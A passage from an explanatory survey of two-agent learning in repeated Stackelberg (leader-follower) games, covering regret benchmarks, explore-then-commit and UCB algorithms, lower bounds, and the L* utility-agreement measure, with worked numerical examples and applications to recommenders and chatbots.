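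Gan and colleagues turn this idea into a general bound. They define the inducibility gap Δ as the largest margin for which the leader has, for each reply, a mixture that makes that reply beat all the others by at least that margin. If ε is smaller than Δ, robustness reduces the leader's payoff by at most ε/Δ. The proof combines the equilibrium mixture with a share ε/Δ of the mixture that most favours the desired reply. In the example Δ is 0.05, so the bound allows a loss of 0.2 at ε = 0.01, while the actual loss is 0.01. Once ε exceeds 0.05, no mixture can rule out the worse reply, and the leader's robust payoff drops abruptly from 0.5 to 0.4.

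Mixing would also help the leader in the two games behind the impossibility result. With δ = 0.005, a leader that plays a₁ 90% of the time and a₂ otherwise makes b₁ the follower's better reply by at least 0.015 in both games, and earns 0.59 without knowing which game it is in. As before, mixing doesn't help in Donahue and colleagues' own model, where the follower sees the leader's action before choosing its own. The follower would earn only about 0.06 per round from this mix, compared with 0.6 if the two always played (a₂, b₁).

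Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the robust strategy does at least 0.25 better than both the ordinary equilibrium strategy and the maximin strategy against a follower that makes small errors. They also prove that even closely approximating the robust strategy is computationally intractable in general, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. This hardness applies to large games and is separate from the difficulty of learning the rewards.

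More recent proposals handle other kinds of uncertainty. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) considers a leader with multiple followers, who may settle on any of several equilibria. The leader plans for the one that is worst for her. The paper points out that the equilibrium she likes best may not even be Pareto-efficient for the followers, so she has little reason to expect it. These followers make no errors, but a slight change in the leader's choice can sharply change their set of equilibria, which is another source of the discontinuity that makes learning difficult.

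*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) applies the leader-follower model to agents built on large language models and measures each agent's error separately. The leader's regret is the value it loses by not choosing the best policy, assuming that the follower responds optimally to each one. The follower's regret is its distance from its best response to the policy the leader chose. Both regrets can be small even when the leader does poorly. In Game 1, if the leader plays a₁ and the follower replies b₂, the leader's regret is zero and the follower's is 0.005, but the leader earns 0.2 instead of the 0.6 it expected. The paper acknowledges that the leader's actual payoff can differ from the expected one and claims no bound on the difference. The γ-tolerant benchmark is designed to handle that difference, and neither of these newer proposals offers a substitute that covers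 both agents.

### Whether the target should depend on the other learner

Donahue and colleagues set targets that depend only on the game and stay the same whatever algorithms the agents run. They list this as one of the differences between their benchmark and earlier work on separate learners. External and swap regret, by contrast, depend on how the other agent actually behaved.

One argument for a fixed benchmark is that a poor result should not look good just because the other agent played badly. In the game where both agents want (a₁, b₁), suppose the follower replies at random. The leader then gets 0.355 on average from a₁ and 0.45 from a₂, so it does best to play a₂ and has no external regret. The follower earns 0.025, and its external regret is only 0.005 per round, because b₁ would have given it 0.03. Judged against the behaviour each agent faced, the pair looks nearly faultless,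 but the leader falls short of its γ-tolerant target by 0.06 per round and the follower by 0.015. A fixed benchmark also lets a designer compare different pairs of algorithms on the same game, which is difficult if the benchmark changes with each pair.

However, a fixed benchmark can penalize an agent for something outside its control. No leader could earn 0.51 against that random follower, so the shortfall of 0.06 doesn't measure how well the leader learned. A fixed benchmark can also hide an agent's own failure. Suppose the leader always plays a₁ and the follower answers with b₁ only a tenth of the time. The follower earns 0.04 per round, which exactly meets its γ-tolerant target, but it would earn 0.36 more per round by always playing b₁. External regret would include this loss.

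A target that depends on the game is therefore better for judging a pair of learners, and one that depends on the opponent is better for judging a single learner. Donahue and colleagues in effect use both kinds. They measure results against the fixed targets, but their main guarantee also requires the follower's replies to come close to the best reply to each action the leader plays.

Even together, the two measures can fail to detect a poor outcome. If the agents in this game always play (a₂, b₁), the follower plays its best reply, the leader's external regret is 0.01 per round, and each agent is within 0.01 of its γ-tolerant target. Yet the agents earn a total of only 0.53, compared with 0.91 under (a₁, b₁).

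## Learning algorithms that give both players low regret

Two learners with identical goals can still miss the lowered targets. Donahue and colleagues show this with ExploreThenCommit, a simple bandit algorithm that tries every action equally often for a fixed number of rounds, then spends the remaining rounds playing whichever action had the highest average reward. A single learner facing fixed average rewards can get sublinear regret this way, but when both agents use the algorithm, both can have linear regret.

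### A leader that learns too early

The example is a variant of the earlier game in which both agents want (a₁, b₁):

| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a₁** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0 |
| **Leader plays a₂** | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2 |

In every cell, the leader's reward is 0.2 higher than the follower's, so the agents rank the cells identically. The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁), the cell both rank highest. The γ-tolerant targets stay at 0.6 and 0.4 for every γ up to 1, because a mistake lowers both agents' rewards by the same amount and the penalty in the benchmark offsets that loss.

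The follower runs a separate copy of ExploreThenCommit for each leader action. After a₁ it alternates between b₁ and b₂ until it has tried each E times, and it does the same after a₂. Suppose the leader finishes exploring while the follower is still alternating. The leader's average reward is then about 0.40 from a₁, halfway between 0.6 and 0.2, and about 0.45 from a₂, so it commits to a₂. The follower later settles on b₁, and the pair stays at (0.5, 0.3), where each agent loses 0.1 per round.

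More exploration by the leader makes this outcome more likely, as long as the follower is still alternating. The leader picks a₂ about 64% of the time after trying each action 100 times, and about 98% of the time after trying each 3,200 times. The extra data helps it accurately estimate each action's reward against an alternating follower, but the follower will behave differently later. Donahue and colleagues use a cruder figure of 25% in their proof, which is enough to show that both agents have a regret of at least 0.025 per round.

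A leader that explores for longer than the follower collects some data after the follower has settled, which dilutes the misleading early data. In this game, the leader's average for a₁ is higher than for a₂ once less than two-thirds of its observations come from the follower's exploration period. If a₁ and a₂ were closer in value, that fraction would have to be smaller, and the leader doesn't know how close they are.

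The leader also can't simply wait for the follower to learn. The follower learns how to reply to a₁ only in rounds when the leader plays a₁, so the leader has to play each action many times before its own observations are useful. Donahue and colleagues point out that when the utilities are identical, this is essentially a known problem called "corralling bandits", in which a master algorithm chooses among other learning algorithms. Here, each leader action corresponds to one of those algorithms.

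### Exploring twice and discarding the first data

The first remedy, ExploreThenCommitThrowOut, adds a phase at the start from which the leader keeps no data:

1. The leader cycles through its actions until the follower has tried every reply to every action E₂ times. The leader ignores its own rewards.
2. For each leader action, the follower commits to the reply with the highest average reward.
3. The leader plays each of its actions another E₁ times and records the rewards.
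4. The leader commits to the action with the highest average in step 3.

In the game above, 1,800 tries of each option are enough to make a difference of 0.1 three times its standard error. Step 1 then takes 7,200 rounds, at an average loss of 0.175 per round for each agent, and step 3 takes 3,600 rounds, at an average loss of 0.05. If the comparisons are correct, each agent loses 1,440 in total and the pair then stays at (0.6, 0.4). Committing to a₂ would have made each of them lose close to 100,000 over a million rounds.

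That calculation uses the size of the differences, which the agents don't know. They need an exploration period that works in every game. If they explore for N rounds, they can lose an amount proportional to N, and their estimates still have errors of about 1/√N, which can cost T/√N over the remaining rounds. For a million rounds, leaving out constant factors, the costs are:

| Rounds of exploration | Cost of exploring | Remaining error | Cost of the errors |
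|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 3,200 |

The two costs balance when N is T^(2/3), and the regret then also grows as T^(2/3). With the numbers of actions included, Donahue and colleagues' bound is proportional to

(|A| × |B| × log T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

These errors limit each agent's regret against its γ-tolerant target. Suppose that after exploring, the follower's replies are within ε of its best ones, and the leader's action is within ε of the best available against those replies. Each agent then earns at least the amount in its bracket at that ε, before the penalty, minus ε. Its target is at most that amount plus ε, so its regret is at most 2ε per round.

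The proof uses wide safety margins. With 10,000 observations and a horizon of a million rounds, it allows for an error of 0.37 in an average whose standard error is 0.01. At that horizon, the theorem guarantees little in absolute terms. It is more informative about how regret grows over longer interactions.

### Followers that keep changing their replies

ExploreThenCommitThrowOut works because the follower permanently settles on one reply to each action. Other followers may keep switching between replies that they can't tell apart. If those replies give the leader very different rewards, the value of an action can change after the leader has committed to it.

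ExploreThenUCB lets the leader keep adjusting. The leader again plays each action E times and discards the rewards. It then uses an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which gives each action the score

average reward since the discard + 10 × √(log T / number of plays since the discard),

capped at 1, and plays the action with the highest score. An action can score well because it pays well or because the leader has rarely tried it. If an action starts to pay less, its average falls and the leader moves to another one.

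The follower can use any algorithm whose errors become small soon enough. Once the leader has played an action more than E times, every later reply to that action must be nearly as good as the follower's best reply. With two actions each and a million rounds, it must be within about 0.04 of the best, ignoring constant factors. The condition must hold in every round with high probability, so a good average isn't enough. ExploreThenCommit and ActiveArmElimination both satisfy it. ActiveArmElimination tries all remaining replies equally often and drops any whose average falls clearly below the best. Donahue and colleagues don't expect UCB to satisfy the condition, because it keeps total loss low without guaranteeing a good choice in any given round.

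The leader's guarantee comes from comparing every action with a cautious choice, the action with the best worst-case rating, V(ε), where ε is the largest error the follower makes after the waiting phase. Since the follower now gives only near-best replies, the cautious action's average payoff is at least V(ε). The bonus covers the noise, so the action's score is also at least V(ε). The leader chooses another action only if that action scores at least as high, so any action it plays many times must have an average payoff close to V(ε) or higher.

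The follower is at risk if the leader spends a long time on an action outside Aε, the set of leader actions that the follower's target allows for. Such an action gives the leader less than V(ε) − ε whichever near-best reply the follower chooses, so the leader gives it up after a number of plays proportional to log T / ε². Together, these rounds, the waiting phase and the follower's remaining errors again give both agents regret that grows as T^(2/3).

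The guarantee is weaker when the follower learns more slowly. If the follower's error after E plays shrinks as E^(−1/4) instead of E^(−1/2), the leader has to wait longer, and the bound grows as T^(4/5) instead of T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is about 63,000 instead of 10,000. To choose E, the leader needs to know the length of the interaction, how many replies the follower has and roughly how fast it learns, but a leader that sees only its own rewards may know none of these.

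The waiting is also easier to arrange when the leader is a recommender system, because its designer can make it hold off drawing conclusions while users discover what they like. With a chatbot, the user leads and would have to try each way of prompting many times, then disregard the early results. Donahue and colleagues suggest that designers could build or encourage such behaviour, but leave open which other leader algorithms would give both agents low regret.

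### Why the T^(2/3) rate cannot be improved

A single bandit learner can get its regret down to about √T. Donahue and colleagues prove that two learners can't do this against the γ-tolerant targets in every game. They again use two games that differ in one of the follower's rewards, with δ now proportional to T^(−1/3). For a million rounds, δ = 0.01 gives the following rewards:

| | Game 3: b₁ | Game 3: b₂ | Game 4: b₁ | Game 4: b₂ |
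|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a₁** | 0.51, 0.01 | 0, **0** | 0.51, 0.01 | 0, **0.02** |
| **Leader plays a₂** | 0.50, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.03 |

In Game 3, the targets are 0.51 for the leader and 0.01 for the follower, and the pair meets them by playing (a₁, b₁). In Game 4, the targets are 0.50 and 0.03, and the pair meets them by playing a₂. To find out which game they are in, the agents have to try (a₁, b₂), which gives the leader nothing and the follower at most 0.02, when it could have had 0.03 after a₂.

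After 10,000 tries of (a₁, b₂), the difference between the follower's two possible averages is only twice its standard error. The leader loses about 5,000 on those tries. If the agents never try the pair, they have to play the same way in both games. If they always play a₂, the leader loses 10,000 in Game 3, and if they always play (a₁, b₁), the follower loses 20,000 in Game 4. If they mix the two, the larger loss is still at least about 6,700. The loss from testing the pair and the loss from not testing it both grow as T^(2/3).

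A single learner choosing between actions worth 0.50 and 0.51 also needs tens of thousands of tries to tell them apart, but it loses only 0.01 each time it tries the worse action. The learner needs precise estimates only for actions nearly as good as the best. The two agents in Games 3 and 4 need a precise estimate for a pair of actions that loses the leader half the scale every time they play it. For T = 1,000,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, before constant factors.

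As with the equilibrium payoffs, the proof covers a central planner that sees both rewards, so sharing information would not restore the √T rate. The result also holds for every γ up to 1, so a larger tolerance would not help either. The effect of the number of leader actions remains open. The algorithms' upper bound grows as |A|^(1/3), while the lower bound doesn't depend on |A|. With 1,000 leader actions, the two differ by a factor of ten, ignoring logarithms and constants.

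### A faster rate against the weaker target

PhasedUCB achieves the √T rate against the self-γ-tolerant benchmark when paired with a follower that uses ActiveArmElimination. For each leader action, this follower goes through phases in which it tries every reply it has not yet eliminated equally often, with about four times as many tries in each new phase. The leader has to know this schedule and see the follower's actions.

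The leader keeps a separate average and bonus for each pair of actions. It identifies which replies the follower was still trying in the last phase, and rates each of its own actions by the highest average plus bonus among those replies. It then plays the action with the highest rating. The leader has no waiting phase and discards no data.

In the game where ExploreThenCommit failed, keeping a separate average for each pair of actions prevents the distortion. The leader's estimate for (a₁, b₁) approaches 0.6 however often the follower plays b₂. The leader comes to favour a₁ because the best cell for a₁ has a higher value than the best cell for a₂, and the follower soon drops b₂.

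After the leader has played an action n times, both agents' errors on that action are on the order of √(|B| × log T / n). Because these errors shrink from the start, they add up to regret proportional to √(|A| × |B| × T × log T). This regret nearly matches the lower bound that Donahue and colleagues prove for this benchmark.

But much of the improvement comes from the low target. In Game 4, the leader keeps returning to a₁ while the follower is still trying both replies, because (a₁, b₁) looks slightly better than a₂. The leader earns only about 0.26 on average in those rounds, but these low earnings don't count as regret against a self-tolerant target of 0.01. The tolerance also has to be larger than for the other algorithms. With two actions each and a million rounds, Donahue and colleagues' condition gives a γ of about 0.24, ignoring constant factors.

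### Two UCB learners in a fixed game

A waiting phase might seem unnecessary if the leader never commits. Yu and Chen examine this in fixed games where the follower has a unique best reply to each action. They show that when both agents use ordinary UCB, the leader can have linear regret. Their example has these rewards:

| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a₁** | 0.95, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.2 |
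| **Leader plays a₂** | 1, 0.8 | 0, 0.79 |

Both agents get their highest reward from (a₂, b₁), which is the equilibrium. After a₂, the follower's rewards for its two replies differ by only 0.01, so at first it tries them about equally often. The leader therefore gets about 0.5 from a₂ and soon prefers a₁. It returns to a₂ only when the exploration bonus makes up the difference. If the agents set their bonuses for a 1% chance of error, this happens only about 180 times in a million rounds. The follower can learn how to reply to a₂ only in those rounds, so it never finds out that b₁ is better.

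The two players end up playing (a₁, b₁) most of the time. The leader gets 0.95 instead of 1, while the follower gets 0.3 instead of 0.8, so the follower loses ten times as much. Yu and Chen measure the follower's regret by comparing each reply with the best reply to the leader's action, so their measure doesn't include this loss of 0.5 per round. By that measure, a UCB follower's regret grows only as log T, whatever the leader does.

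Yu and Chen derive this failure by hand, assuming for simplicity that the agents receive exact average rewards. They note that earlier work proved average convergence for two UCB learners that receive the same reward. Agreeing only on the best outcome is evidently not enough to guarantee convergence. In their example, the follower's choice after a₂ matters 100 times as much to the leader as to the follower.

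### Forcing the leader to keep exploring

Yu and Chen restore convergence by making the leader explore more. One of their leader algorithms is a variant of EXP3, which picks actions at random but favors those that have yielded high rewards. The variant makes the leader pick uniformly at random in a share of the rounds on the order of T^(−1/3). Over a million rounds, this is about 10,000 rounds of forced exploration, the same order as Donahue and colleagues' waiting phase. When the follower uses UCB, the probability that the leader plays its equilibrium action in the final round approaches 1 as T grows.

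The other algorithm, UCBE, keeps the UCB rule but makes the bonus much larger, so every action gets enough plays for the follower to settle and the early misleading rewards become a small part of the average. But the bonus has to depend on the smallest gaps in both agents' rewards, and a leader that observes only its own rewards cannot determine the follower's smallest gap.

These guarantees can require extremely long interactions. In the example above, the follower's gap is 0.01 and the leader's is 0.05. With the unspecified constants set to 1 and a 1% chance of error, both bounds become useful only after more than a trillion rounds. The algorithms may converge much sooner than the bounds imply, but the theorems don't prove that they do.

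Yu and Chen also simulated each pair five times in one randomly generated game with five actions per agent. The leader's average regret fell towards zero with both pairs. This is limited evidence about hard games, because in a random game of that size the smallest gap between the follower's best and second-best replies averages about 0.04, four times the gap in the example where ordinary UCB fails. Yu and Chen did not report simulating that failure.

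### Calibrated followers and followers that already know their rewards

In *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023) consider a follower that doesn't see the leader's action, so it forecasts the action and plays the best reply to its forecast. The forecasts are calibrated, meaning that in the rounds when the follower puts the chance of an action at 70%, the leader plays it about 70% of the time. As Donahue and colleagues describe the result, the leader again waits for the follower to partially converge, and the leader's average payoff approaches the equilibrium value as the number of rounds goes to infinity. The guarantee covers only the leader, and rewards in the model have no noise. The follower doesn't need to learn its own rewards, so its errors come from mispredicting the leader.

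Much other work assumes the follower makes no errors. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* assumes that followers always give their best reply to the leader's current strategy, and describes this assumption as consistent with the literature. A leader can then learn a lot from a single reply. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, when the leader also sees each follower's type, it works in stages, mapping the boundaries where each type's reply changes and narrowing down the mixed strategies that could still be best. If the followers were still learning, a mistaken reply could lead the leader to put one of those boundaries in the wrong place.

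Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, reduce the leader's regret over T rounds from about T^(2/3) to about √T in a setting of this kind. In each round, both players see relevant information, such as how crowded each part of an airport is. The leader, a security service in this example, commits to a random mixture of actions, and a follower of one of K types plays its best response. The leader knows each type's utility function but never learns which type it faced.

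The leader can therefore work out in advance how each type would reply to any mixture and what payoff the leader would get. If the types arrive at random, the leader's expected payoff from a mixture is an average of K known numbers, weighted by how common each type is. Only the weights are unknown, and they are the same for every mixture, so the leader can use rewards from good mixtures to estimate the payoffs of bad ones. In Games 3 and 4, by contrast, the agents can get the information they need only by playing the bad pair. Balcan and colleagues also get the √T rate when an adversary chooses the follower types and the side information is random, but no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if the adversary chooses both.

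## How much the two utilities must agree

The algorithms described so far work in every game, but only against lowered targets. Donahue and colleagues also prove a result that keeps the original equilibrium payoffs as targets but applies only to games in which no two outcomes are nearly equal for one agent and far apart for the other. In those games, both agents can have regret of about √T.

### Comparing differences in value

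An outcome is a pair of actions, one from each agent. For any two outcomes, take the difference between them in one agent's average reward and divide it by the difference in the other's. L* is the largest ratio that any two outcomes give, with either agent's difference on top:

L* = max over i ≠ j and (a, b) ≠ (a′, b′) of |vᵢ(a, b) − vᵢ(a′, b′)| / |vⱼ(a, b) − vⱼ(a′, b′)|.

If both agents are indifferent between two outcomes, the ratio counts as 1. If only one of them is indifferent, the ratio is infinite. L* is never below 1, because either utility difference can be the numerator.

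The formula ignores which outcome each agent prefers, so two agents can disagree about everything and still have a low L*. Donahue and colleagues give a family of such games, and this is one of them:

| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a₁** | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| **Leader plays a₂** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |

The agents rank the four cells in opposite orders, and whatever one gains by moving between cells, the other loses, so L* is 1, the same as when the utilities are identical. The equilibrium, (a₁, b₂), gives the follower 0.2, although its best cell gives it 0.6. A low L* makes the equilibrium easier to learn, but the equilibrium can still be poor for one of the agents.

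Agents can also agree on the best outcome and have a high L*. Applied to games from earlier sections, the definition gives:

| Game | How the agents rank the outcomes | L* |
|---|---|---|
| The game where two ExploreThenCommit learners fail | Identically | 1 |
| The small example from the opening section | Different favourites | 8 |
| The game where the follower's target falls from 0.40 to 0.04 | Same favourite | 37 |
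| Yu and Chen's game, where two UCB learners fail | Same favourite | 100 |
| Games 1 and 2, built for a million rounds | Different favourites | 800 |

In Games 1 and 2, the follower's choice of reply to a₁ changes the leader's utility by 0.4 and the follower's by δ, so L* is 0.4/δ. L* is therefore 400 for δ = 0.001 and 800 for δ = 0.0005, the value used earlier for a million rounds. Because δ shrinks as 1/√T, L* grows as √T. The paper's text gives 1/√T instead, but its definition of L* rules out values below 1.

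### An algorithm that allows for the follower's errors

The leader's algorithm, LipschitzUCB, has no waiting phase and discards no data. The leader sees only its own rewards and gives each action the score

average reward + (10 + C × L) × √(|B| × log T / number of plays),

capped at 1, and plays the action with the highest score. L is the leader's upper estimate of L*, and C is a constant that describes how fast the follower learns.

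The term with the 10 in the bonus covers noise, as in ordinary UCB. The term with C × L covers the follower's errors. After the leader has played an action n times, the follower's total loss from imperfect replies to that action is at most C × √(|B| × n × log T), so its average loss per play is at most C × √(|B| × log T / n). If the follower loses 0.01 by choosing one reply over another, the leader's reward changes by at most L × 0.01. Apart from noise, the leader's average reward for the action can therefore be wrong by at most L times the follower's average loss.

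With this bonus, the score of an action is very unlikely to fall below what the action would pay if the follower replied perfectly. The follower's early mistakes can then no longer make the leader abandon the equilibrium action for good, as they did in Yu and Chen's example. The leader's regret against its equilibrium payoff is at most proportional to

L × √(T × |A| × |B| × log T),

and the bound for the follower has L² in place of L. One factor of L comes from the wider bonus, which makes the leader spend longer on worse actions. The other comes from the follower's stake in the leader's choice, since an action that costs the leader 0.01 can cost the follower up to L × 0.01.

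The theorem requires the follower's total loss on each action to stay within the limit above at every point in the interaction. UCB and ActiveArmElimination meet this requirement. ExploreThenCommit doesn't, because it tries bad replies as often as good ones throughout its exploration phase. When the leader used ExploreThenUCB instead, ExploreThenCommit qualified and UCB probably did not.

### How long the guarantee takes to matter

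The bound can be uninformative for a long time even when L* is modest. For the small example game, with L set to 8 and the unspecified constants set to 1, it gives these limits on average regret:

| Rounds | Leader, per round | Follower, per round |
|---|---|---|
| One million | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| One billion | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The follower's equilibrium payoff in this game is 0.2, so a limit of 0.48 gives no information about how it will do. After a billion rounds, the theorem guarantees the follower most of its equilibrium payoff. The agents may learn much faster, since the bound covers the worst game with the same L*.

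In Games 1 and 2, L* is about 0.8√T, so the leader's bound is proportional to T and the follower's grows even faster. The theorem is therefore consistent with the impossibility result. It guarantees sublinear regret for both agents only if L* is well below the fourth root of T, which is about 32 for a million rounds.

The leader also has to supply L without seeing the follower's rewards, so it can't calculate L* from its own data. If it picks a value below L*, the guarantee no longer applies. If it picks 16 when L* is 8, the follower's bound is four times as high as necessary.

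The proof needs less agreement than the definition of L* requires, because it uses only two comparisons. The first compares each reply with the follower's best reply to the same leader action, which limits how much the follower's errors can reduce the leader's utility. The second compares the equilibrium with the outcome of each other leader action when the follower gives its best reply, which limits how much the leader's errors can reduce the follower's utility.

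In the small example game, when the follower errs, the leader loses at most 8 times as much as the follower. But if the leader wrongly plays a₁ and the follower replies perfectly, the leader loses 0.3 and the follower loses only 0.1, one third as much. The product of these two ratios, about 2.7, could replace the factor of 64 in the follower's bound. Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that their condition covers more outcomes than related work requires, and suggest relaxing it.

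### Conditions that cover only near-best replies

Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020) earlier used a condition of this narrower kind in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*. In their model, the leader commits to a policy, the follower responds, and both then learn the state of the world, which affects their payoffs. The states can come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. In their main example, a drug company designs a clinical trial for each new drug, and a regulator sees the result and decides whether to approve the drug.

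The leader forecasts the state and chooses the policy with the best worst case, assuming that the follower's reply is within ε of its best. The price of this caution is the gap between two payoffs: what the leader could get if the follower always picked the most helpful near-best reply, and what the cautious policy guarantees. Camara and colleagues assume that this gap is at most proportional to ε. Their limit on the leader's average regret then has the form

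price of caution + (1/ε) × (follower's regret + forecasting and rounding errors).

If the terms in the second bracket add up to 0.0001, the leader can set ε to 0.01. The second part is then 0.01, and the price of caution is some multiple of 0.01. As the errors shrink, the leader can lower ε so that both parts approach zero. If the price of caution stayed at 0.1 however small ε became, the bound could never fall below 0.1.

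The multiple can be large. In Game 1 with δ = 0.0005, a follower that answers a₁ with b₂ a fifth of the time loses 0.0001 per round on average, while the leader loses 0.08, or 800 times as much. Every game without exact ties has some multiple that is large enough, but no single multiple works for all games. Camara and colleagues say their assumption is convenient but not necessary, and they relax it in an appendix. According to Donahue and colleagues, the relaxed versions allow linear regret in the worst case.

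Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, object that few games satisfy such an assumption, because it must hold for every possible forecast of the state. A leader that knows the payoffs can often avoid near-ties by choosing its policy carefully. Collina et al. call a policy stable if every reply other than the follower's best one either leaves the follower substantially worse off or gives the leader nearly the same payoff.

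The drug example shows how a leader can make its policy stable. Suppose a third of drugs are good, and the regulator gets 1 for each correct decision and 0 for each mistake. The company's best trial recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones. Good and bad drugs are then equally common among those recommended, so the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting them. Two-thirds of all drugs reach the market if it approves them, and none do if it rejects them. If the trial recommends only 40% of the bad drugs, the approval rate falls by about 0.07, to 0.6, but the regulator gains about 0.07 per drug by following the recommendation rather than rejecting every drug. The company accepts the lower approval rate so that it doesn't depend on how the regulator breaks a tie.

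A similar approach works with contracts that pay the follower a fixed share of revenue. Suppose working brings in 1 and costs the follower 0.05, while shirking brings in 0.5 and costs nothing. At a 10% share, the follower nets 0.05 either way, but the leader keeps 0.90 if the follower works and 0.45 if it shirks. Raising the share to 11% costs the leader 0.01 and makes working better for the follower by 0.005.

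Collina and colleagues prove that a leader can always find near-optimal stable policies for contracts of this kind, and for trial-design problems with two possible states, such as drugs that either work or don't. They also show that some games have no such policies. In Game 1, for example, a₁ is unstable because the follower's utility barely falls if it plays b₂, while the leader's falls by 0.4. The action a₂ is stable, but it gives the leader 0.5 instead of 0.6.

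Their guarantee also assumes that the follower has low swap regret for each combination of policy and recommendation that the leader offers, and that the follower can't predict the states in ways the leader can't. The guarantee covers only the leader's payoff, and the follower's good performance is one of its assumptions. Donahue and colleagues derive guarantees for both agents, but the rewards in their setting have fixed averages, so neither result is a special case of the other.

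Fully shared rewards are the simplest case. *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* (Kao, Wei and Subramanian, 2022) studies two agents with a common goal. As in the strongly decentralised version of Donahue and colleagues' model, the leader can't see the follower's action. The paper also covers multi-step tasks, where the agents' joint actions affect what happens next. L* is 1 when the average rewards are identical, so LipschitzUCB covers the one-step version of this problem. The equilibrium is also the best outcome for both agents when they share rewards, unlike in the game with opposite rankings.

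### What is known about real pairs

A low L* is hard to achieve when there are many outcomes, because a single mismatched pair is enough to raise it. Two agents with five actions each have 25 outcomes, which form 300 pairs. If every average reward were an independent random number between 0 and 1, L* would typically be around 10 with two actions each and several hundred with five each. Real utilities are rarely independent, but the calculation suggests that a designer shouldn't assume L* is low just because the agents' interests broadly agree.

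*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between what a platform promotes and what its users say they want. This pre-registered audit of Twitter compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected.

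The study also examined a ranking based on users' stated preferences. This ranking reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but may have shown users more posts that they already agreed with. A ranking that better fits what users say they want can therefore harm society, which matters if the platform's utility is supposed to include such harms.

The audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preferences can conflict, but we can't calculate L* from it. Comparing two feeds shows which one users prefer on average, while L* depends on how much each agent's value changes between particular outcomes. L* can be 1 even when the two sides conflict, as in the game with opposite rankings, and it can be 100 even when they agree on the best post. Stated preferences and engagement are also only proxies for what the user and the company value, and they have no common scale. Halving all the engagement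 scores would change L* without changing either side's ranking.

More detailed data would help, but the theorem needs an upper limit on L*, which is hard to measure. Suppose two posts differ by 0.4 in value to the platform, and a survey estimates that they differ by 0 to the user, with a standard error of 0.05. The true difference to the user could plausibly be as large as 0.1, giving a ratio of 4, or as small as zero, giving an infinite ratio. Researchers could therefore rule out a ratio much below 4 for these posts, but not a very high one. To set an upper limit on L*, they would need to show that every such difference in value to the user is clearly above zero. For the narrower conditions, they could focus on choices that are close to the user's best.

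### Whether richer feedback would help

Donahue and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce near-ties by letting agents express their preferences in more detail. This should help when a coarse measure creates the tie. Suppose a film service is rewarded for thumbs-up ratings, and a user gives a thumbs-up to two films worth 0.6 and 0.9 to her. The service is indifferent between them, so the ratio is infinite. If she could rate them 6 and 9 out of 10, and the service were rewarded in proportion, the ratio would be 1.

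Two films worth 0.61 and 0.64 might still both get a 6, which would make the ratio infinite again. But confusing them would lower the user's utility by only 0.03. L* can therefore exaggerate the problem, because it depends only on ratios and not on how much utility the user could lose.

Richer feedback can't remove a tie that reflects what someone values. If the user is indifferent between two films and the service earns far more from one of them, detailed ratings will confirm her indifference. But they may reduce noise, which lets the agents detect smaller differences even if L* stays the same.

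Better feedback also has no effect on a system that ignores it when choosing what to do. Suppose a designer changes a chatbot's reward so that 10% of it comes from the user's reward and 90% from the chatbot's original objective. In Game 2, with the user as leader and δ = 0.0005, this has the following effects:

| | Original chatbot | Chatbot with 10% weight on the user |
|---|---|---|
| L* | 800 | about 10 |
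| Equilibrium | (a₂, b₁) | (a₁, b₁) |
| User's reward at equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot's original objective at equilibrium | 0.6 | 0.0005 |

The user's reward now gives the chatbot a clear reason to answer a₁ with b₁, so the near-tie disappears and the equilibrium becomes much easier to learn. But the user can now safely choose a₁, which raises the user's utility by 0.1 and lowers the chatbot's original objective by almost 0.6. If that objective represents a social norm that the developer wanted to protect, the change nearly eliminates that protection.

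## What happens when a learner chooses its algorithm strategically

The guarantees so far assume that each agent runs the algorithm its designer assigned. An agent that cares only about its own utility may do better with a different one. Researchers study this by treating the choice of algorithm as a move in a larger game, where the payoffs are the average rewards the chosen algorithms earn. A pair of algorithms is stable if neither agent could gain much by switching while the other keeps its algorithm. A pair can be unstable even if it gives both agents low regret. An agent could also abandon a rule designed to maximise joint welfare.

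### A follower that steers the leader

Yu and Chen give an example with these average rewards:

| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a₁** | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| **Leader plays a₂** | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

The follower's best reply to either of the leader's actions is b₁. If the follower always plays b₁, the leader gets 0.3 from a₁ and 0.2 from a₂, so it learns to play a₁, and the follower gets 0.1. Now suppose the follower knows the leader's rewards and answers a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁. The leader then gets 0.1 from a₁ and 0.2 from a₂, so it learns to play a₂. The follower's payoff rises from 0.1 to 1, while the leader's falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

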